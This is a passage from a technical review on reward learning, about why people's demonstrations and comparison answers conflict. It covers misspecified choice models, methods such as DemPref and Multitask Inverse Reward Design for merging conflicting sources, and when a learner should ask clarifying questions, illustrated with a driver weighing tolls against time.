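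Researchers examined 44 cases in which the same person had rated the same chatbot reply to the same message at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as apparent confusion about the task, and one as a real but unsettled preference. One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The classification depends heavily on whether the content seemed to offer any basis for a preference, so the shares are rough, and they apply only to inconsistent ratings, not to ratings in general.

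A second analysis compared people's harmfulness ratings of prompts that meant the same thing but used different words. Of 281 pairs of ratings, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, all 281 pairs of ratings came from only three pairs of prompts, too few to estimate reliably how common the problem is.

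Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a better noise model could account for all this. They accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from, but argue that a non-attitude or an effect of wording should not be treated the same way. In a cross-source check, non-attitudes behave like a β of zero on some questions, so they can hide agreement but do not favour a different trade-off. Constructed preferences, however, can change the weights. If questions that mention money give the driver a toll weight of −2.5 and questions that mention time give −1.5, the −2 from a mixed survey depends on the mix of questions.

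The deciding experiment randomly varies the wording of the question and the order of the options. If rewording changes the toll weight by as much as the gap between demonstrations and comparisons, that gap needs no other explanation. Repeating the question word for word is a weaker test because the same cues may produce the same answer.

### Causes, patterns and experiments

| Cause | Pattern in the predictions | Deciding experiment |
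|---|---|---|
| Limited skill | Failures where the task is hard to carry out | Let a machine carry out the person's choice |
| Teaching | Informative detours and loops | Vary whether people believe a machine is learning from them |
| Wrong choice set | Failures only where an option was unavailable or unnoticed | Make the option available and visible |
| Wrong comparison model | Failures on partial clips but not on complete trips | Use complete trips, or train people to judge in one way |
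| Missing feature | Errors that follow something outside the reward | Vary that feature alone in both sources |
| Different role, time or group | Good predictions within each source, and a gap that closes with matching | Match the sources, then change one thing at a time |
| Weakness of will, image or aspiration | Choices that change with delay or audience, except perhaps for aspiration | Vary the delay and the audience |
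| Constructed answers | Answers that change with wording or order | Reword and reorder the same question |

### Causes that look the same

More trips under different conditions can separate some of these causes without a special experiment. Suppose the motorway toll falls from €4 to €2. If the driver often fails to merge, she will still reach the motorway on only about 57% of mornings. She will take it on 98% of mornings if she likes the scenery on the back road, and on 99% if a euro is really worth 2.5 minutes to her. A few weeks of trips would confirm or rule out the merging problem, but telling 98% from 99% would take many hundreds of trips.

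Failing to merge and lacking a transponder both predict 57%. If neither depends on anything in the records, no number of trips will distinguish them. Freedman and colleagues treat a missing ability as one kind of choice-set error. A role and a missing feature are also indistinguishable when drivers supply all the trips and would-be passengers supply all the answers, because "being a passenger" is then a feature that never varies within a source. Loops over safe tiles look the same whether people are teaching or enjoy walking on those tiles.

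Weakness of will cannot be identified from behaviour alone. A person who wants cake and gets it eats the same meals in every restaurant as a person who wants to avoid cake and always fails. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour does not uniquely determine what a person wants and how she pursues it. Observing her in more environments or favouring simple explanations doesn't solve this. They conclude that the analyst needs normative assumptions, for example about which choices count as mistakes. Answering a comparison is also behaviour, so adding comparisons helps only if the analyst assumes something about how a person's answers relate to what she wants.

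### How small errors change the reward

Even a small mistake in the choice model can make the check fail. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) analyze what a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model would infer from unlimited demonstrations by someone who doesn't follow that model. If only β is wrong, the learner still ranks all policies correctly. Any other error in the choice model can change the ranking. Even then, the learner will find the best policy if, in every state, the person takes the best action most often and sometimes takes each of the others.

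In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the size of the error with a STARC distance, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way. If the learner's discount factor or its model of where actions lead is even slightly wrong, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. Two rewards that far apart have almost nothing in common.

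Potential shaping explains the result for discounting. Suppose the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, but the driver's is 0.98. Her driving is consistent with a fitted reward that includes the term 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s), because at 0.99 this term never changes which policy is better. Let Φ be 10,000 on the motorway and 0 elsewhere. At her true discount factor, part of the term no longer cancels, leaving a bonus of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 for every minute on the motorway, which far outweighs a penalty of 1 per minute.

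These worst cases require a reward flexible enough to contain such a term. A reward with weights only on minutes and tolls can't contain one. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward may avoid some of the problems, but the true reward then has to satisfy the restriction.

Data from people are more encouraging. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) fitted two choice models to the same people's behaviour, in a pedestrian task with 52 participants and a highway task with 47. The rewards from the two models were about as similar as the rewards from two training runs of the same model, which correlated at 0.80 to 0.88. This suggests that replacing one plausible choice model with another need not change the reward much, though the agreement doesn't prove either model right, because both could share a false assumption. Before running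 any new experiment, an analyst can refit the reward with several choice models and discount factors to see whether the conflict remains.

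## What should a learner do when the sources conflict?

The driver's answers imply that she dislikes paying a euro in tolls as much as spending two minutes on the road, while her trips imply 2.5 minutes. The experiments that could explain the difference take weeks, but a car that learns from her has to choose a route tomorrow. Most systems that learn from both sources have no procedure for handling such a conflict, because their designers assume that a single reward produced all the data.

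### How combined learners merge the sources

Bıyık and colleagues' algorithm, DemPref, uses demonstrations to form a prior over the reward weights, then updates it with comparisons. They usually set β to 0.02 for demonstrations, which limits the demonstrations' influence regardless of their quality. In their simulated driving task, ten comparisons after one demonstration worked as well as 30 comparisons alone. In a robot-arm task, three demonstrations helped less than one. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are hard to give in this task, and that poor ones concentrate the prior in the wrong place.

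Later methods merge the sources differently. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) fits a separate reward to each of six kinds of feedback and averages the results; one version gives less weight to uncertain rewards. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) turns all feedback into rankings. It ranks the preferred clip in a comparison above the other, and a demonstration above everything the learning agent has done. Baur and colleagues multiply the sources' likelihoods.

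| Method | How it merges the sources | Source of the test data | What the paper scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues | Demonstrations set the prior, comparisons update it | One true reward in simulation, plus small user studies | Similarity to the true weights, users' ratings |
| Metz and colleagues | Average of separate rewards | One true reward in simulation | True return, correlation with the true reward |
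| Brown and colleagues | One loss over all rankings | One true reward in simulation | True return |
| Baur and colleagues | Product of likelihoods | One true reward in simulation | True return, distance from the true reward |

None of the four papers reports how well a reward learned from one source predicts the other. The simulations couldn't have revealed a conflict, because when one reward generates both the trips and the answers, any disagreement between them comes from noise, too little data or a wrong choice model. A learner that ignores conflicts will do as well in such a test as one that handles them properly. To tell the two apart, a designer has to simulate two different rewards, for example with a toll weight of −2 for the answers and −2.5 for the trips, and check whether the learner detects the difference.

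Simulations with a single true reward show how much learned rewards can disagree even when the sources don't conflict. Metz and colleagues found that rewards learned from demonstrations and corrections correlated less with the true reward than those learned from other kinds of feedback, although the same simulator generated all the feedback. In one walking task, rewards with a low correlation still produced nearly expert behaviour. A low correlation between two learned rewards is therefore weak evidence that the two sources reflect different preferences.

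The user studies could have measured how well demonstrations predict comparison answers. In one study, 15 people each gave a robot arm a demonstration and then answered 15 comparisons. Each demonstration implied a probability for each of that person's answers, so the researchers could have scored the prediction by adding up the logarithms of those probabilities. But they had told participants what the robot should do, so the score would have been weak evidence of what people themselves wanted.

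The assumption of a shared reward can also be hard to notice. Brown and colleagues, for example, rank a person's demonstration above the agent's attempts, but students in Basu and colleagues' study often preferred a calmer car to a replay of their own driving. Brown and colleagues also prove that if the total loss is below log 2, or about 0.69, the learned reward agrees with every ranking. Two contradictory rankings keep the loss at about 1.39 or more. A loss that stops falling could therefore be a sign of conflict, although a single careless answer can also stop it from falling.

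### Pooling, freeing weights and widening the posterior

If the failure disappears once each source has its own β, the learner can pool the data, and the noisier source will automatically count for less. For options of similar value, the information in one choice grows with the square of β, so a trip at β = 0.5 counts about a quarter as much as an answer at β = 1.

If one weight causes the failure, partial pooling can let that weight differ between the two sources. The car then has one estimate of how much the driver minds a lost minute and two of how much she minds a toll, and it still has to pick a route. Knowing why the sources disagree may help. For example, if she minds lost minutes more as a passenger than at the wheel, a car that drives her should use the weight from her answers about being driven.

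When the cause of the conflict is unknown, multiplying the likelihoods makes the learner too confident, as it did with Alice's toast and cake. Suppose the answers imply that a euro is worth 2.0 minutes and the trips imply 2.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The combined estimate is 2.25 minutes with a standard deviation of 0.035, so both original estimates are seven standard deviations from it.

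*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) relaxes the assumption behind this product by letting each source judge by its own perturbed version of the reward, with a limit on the total deviation. The sources in that paper all give comparisons, but the same idea works here. If the toll weight in each source can differ from the right one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3, the combined estimate is still 2.25, but its standard deviation becomes 0.22, so both 2.0 and 2.5 are plausible. The analyst needs data from many drivers, not just one, to estimate how large the random amount should be.

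### Asking a deciding question

The learner can also ask for more information. Bıyık and colleagues choose the question with the highest expected information gain about the weights w:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer, and the second is high when the person would find the question hard. An older method considers only the robot's uncertainty, so a question with two identical options is among its best choices. In user studies, people found the questions chosen by information gain significantly easier.

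Suppose the car assigns equal probability to toll weights of −2 and −2.5, with β = 1. Asking the driver to choose between the usual motorway and back road gives 0.13 bits of information about the weight, because the driver would pick the motorway with probability 0.88 under the first weight and 0.5 under the second. Asking whether the driver would pay €8 to save 18 minutes gives 0.47 bits, because the probabilities of paying are 0.88 and 0.12.

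This rule works badly if the learner is confident and wrong. If the demonstrations have made the car 99% sure of −2.5, the expected information from the second question is only 0.02 bits. Bıyık and colleagues stop asking when the expected information from the best question falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05 bits, the car would never discover that the driver's answers contradict her trips. It should therefore also ask a few questions whose answers it can confidently predict, because an unexpected answer would be evidence of a conflict.

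More comparisons also can't show which source to follow, since they only make the estimate from the answers more precise. It is better to use the rule to calculate the information gain about possible causes of the conflict. If the toll drops to €2, each morning's trip gives about 0.2 bits of information about whether the driver often fails to merge or likes the scenery, but only about 0.002 bits about whether she likes the scenery or really minds tolls more.

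Two recent methods collect more data to fill gaps in demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* identifies features that the demonstrations left underspecified and uses comparisons to learn about them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses a robot's inability to tell from demonstrations alone whether apparent indifference to a feature is real. The robot describes the feature in words and asks for a new demonstration. Both methods suit a source that contains too little information about a feature, but in a conflict, each source may determine the feature's weight precisely and still give a different value.

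### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues designed Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) for an agent that has to act now but can learn more later. MIRD takes two conflicting rewards and returns a distribution over rewards.

One baseline shows why Bayes' rule fails when the sources conflict. It treats each of the two input rewards as the true reward plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every weight. The posterior is centred halfway between the two with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the learner is just as confident when the inputs are far apart as when they agree.

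They want the distribution to have four properties:

1. It includes every reward that takes each weight from one input or the other, in case different weights are wrong in each.
2. It includes the trade-offs between those of the two inputs.
3. If both inputs lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution do too.
4. The behaviours that the two inputs favour are about equally common.

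MIRD produces each sample as follows:

1. Draw a share b between 0 and 1. With the settings in the paper, values near 0 and 1 are the most common.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each comes from the soft-optimal policy of the first reward with probability b, and otherwise from that of the second.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to fit a single reward to the whole set, as if one person had produced it.

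Following the fitted reward produces the same average feature totals as the simulated trajectories, so these totals always lie between those of the two inputs. Because return is a weighted sum of feature totals, following a sampled reward always earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two inputs. This also gives MIRD the third property, and drawing b symmetrically gives it the fourth.

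MIRD lacks the first two, as Alice's flights show. One input has weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, which make the \$9 flight best. The other has weights of −9 and −1, which make the \$1 flight best. An even mixture of the two choices averages about \$5 and five hours. The two middle flights have a lower total of dollars and hours than this average, so a reward that reproduces it has to avoid them. At β = 1, the fitted weights on dollars and hours are both positive, at a little over 2, as if Alice liked expensive, long flights. MIRD therefore almost never chooses the \$2 flight, although it may be the best one for her.

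A variant called MIRD-IF simulates trajectories from every reward that mixes the weights of the two inputs. One such reward has −1 for both dollars and hours and favours the \$2 flight, so that flight becomes a real candidate. But the number of mixtures doubles with each disputed weight, so ten disputed weights produce 1,024 mixtures.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods in a simulated kitchen where an agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then cake or toast. No step is reversible. The agent picks the action with the highest

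Q(s, a) − λ × average of max(Q_R(s, wait) − Q_R(s, a), 0),

where the average runs over the rewards R in the distribution. The penalty is large for an action that makes it harder to satisfy some plausible reward later. It applies to single actions and not to whole plans, so the agent can start on a plan and pause when the next step would close off an option.

In the first test, one reward gives 3 for cake and the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. In the second, both give the most for cake. In the third, one rewards only toast, and the other gives a smaller amount, only for cake.

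| Method | Cake against toast, with some value on pasta | Both favour cake | Unequal rewards for toast and cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the rewards | Makes cake or toast | Makes cake | Always makes toast |
| Gaussian baseline | Keeps the flour | Doesn't make cake | Much the same at every degree of imbalance |
| MIRD | Makes dough | Makes cake | Most robust, but sometimes does nothing |
| MIRD-IF | Keeps the flour | Makes cake | Less robust than MIRD, and sometimes does nothing |

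The right action in the first test depends on how the rewards could be wrong. If both high weights could be wrong, the person may want pasta, and the agent should keep the flour. If at least one of the rewards leads to the right meal, making dough brings the agent closer to that meal and keeps both options open. Greater caution protects against more kinds of error but gets less done. The Gaussian baseline is too cautious in the second test. The inputs value cake at about 0.1 and 1, both positive, but the baseline's posterior has a mean of 0.55 and leaves a 22% chance that cake is bad.

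Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD when the agent must act on the distribution and MIRD-IF when robustness matters more. Their evidence comes only from a toy environment with mostly hand-written rewards. MIRD also treats both inputs as exact, so a reward fitted to ten comparisons counts as much as one fitted to a thousand trips. Drawing the inputs from each source's posterior for every sample would avoid this, though each sample already requires its own run of inverse reinforcement learning.

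### From a check to a decision rule

A learner that reacts to every small discrepancy will ask too many questions, so it needs a threshold. The learner can estimate how often a given threshold would raise a false alarm by simulating data from the fitted pooled model.

People may make errors that the simulation leaves out. The study by Ghosal and colleagues suggests a way to allow for this. In it, the same people gave both demonstrations and comparisons for assigned rewards. In such data, the reward behind both sources is the same by design, so most failed checks are false alarms caused by real human errors.

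Simulations with two different rewards show how many conflicts the check would miss. Suppose one driver in five has a conflict, and the statistic has a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 when the reward is shared and 2.5 when there is a conflict. Let the loss be 1 for an unnecessary question and 10 for a missed conflict, which means months of wrong routes.

| False alarms | Missed conflicts | Expected cost per driver |
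|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | 1.07 |
| 5% | 29% | 0.63 |
| 25% | 9% | 0.38 |
| 50% | 3% | 0.47 |

Here a false-alarm rate of 25% is much better than the conventional 5%. But if the car refused to drive after an alarm, and refusing also carried a penalty of 10, 5% would be the best of the four rates. The threshold should therefore depend on what the learner does after an alarm.

Testing each region separately keeps a conflict in one from stopping the learner from acting in the others. The analyst divides the situations in advance into regions, such as free roads, toll roads and bridges. A false alarm then affects only its own region, so at a 5% threshold the learner defers unnecessarily in one region out of 20 on average. The regions can't be too small, because a test on a handful of trips will miss most conflicts.

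Even within a region that fails, many decisions don't depend on the conflict. The second group of travellers valued an hour at \$100 in comparisons and at about \$70 in bookings. Flight B is the best of the four at any value between \$25 and \$133, so an assistant can book it without asking. Now suppose a faster flight costs \$250 more and saves three hours. It is \$50 better than the slower one if an hour is worth \$100, and \$40 worse if an hour is worth \$70. If both values are equally likely, buying the faster flight leaves the traveller \$20 worse off on average than choosing with the right value known, and declining it leaves them \$25 worse off. If giving a reliable answer would take less than \$20 worth of the traveller's time and trouble, the assistant should ask.

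On a longer task, the learner can often postpone the question. If the motorway route and the back road begin with the same stretch, the car can drive that stretch and ask before the junction.

### Using answers to sort people

Stated choices can be useful even when they don't agree with actual ones. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses stated choices to find out what kind of person made each actual choice.

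Their example is the effect of poor health on work among Americans aged 50 to 65. In 2016, a survey asked people how likely they were to be working two years later if their health was good, and if it was poor. A later wave recorded what happened. Simply comparing healthy and unhealthy people in 2018 could mislead, because the two groups already differed. Of those who reported fair or poor health in 2018, 15% had been out of work in 2016, compared with 7% of the rest.

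The method compares people who gave the same answers in 2016 but whose health later differed. It then averages over the whole population:

μ(x) = average over p of E[D | X = x, P = p],

where D is 1 for someone out of work, X is health and P is the person's set of answers. This requires three assumptions. Among people with the same hidden traits, health must be unrelated to how they would choose in either state of health. People with different traits must give different answers, and every kind of person must occur in both good and poor health.

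The method can work even when the answers are badly biased. If everyone greatly overstates their willingness to work, the answers still separate those who would respond strongly to poor health from those who wouldn't. But the method fails if people who dislike work give the same answers as people who enjoy it, perhaps to seem hardworking.

| Method | Effect of poor health on the chance of being out of work | Standard error |
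|---|---|---|
| Actual choices alone | 15.8 points | 1.5 |
| Survey answers taken literally | 24.2 points | 0.9 |
| Actual choices, adjusted using the answers | 13.8 points | 4.2 |

The adjustment changes the estimate from actual choices only slightly, while taking the answers literally gives a much larger effect. Méango and colleagues conclude that the bias in the answers matters more here than the hidden differences between people. They add that this conclusion depends on their assumptions, which the similarity of the first and third estimates does not confirm. Health is also self-reported, so losing a job could change how people describe their health.

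The adjusted estimate uses 879 people with both kinds of data. When the answers and the choices come from different people, the method gives a range instead of a single estimate. The range is narrow if people in poor health gave much the same answers as everyone else, because hidden differences can then distort the comparison only slightly. Méango and colleagues treated the two sources as unmatched, linked them using only gender, and obtained a 95% confidence region of about 4 to 23 points.

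With data from many drivers, an analyst could similarly use the answers to sort people into types, then use only the trips to estimate how each type responds to tolls. This would avoid assuming that answers and trips share a reward, but it would predict what people do even when they disapprove of it, as when someone like Alice chooses cake.
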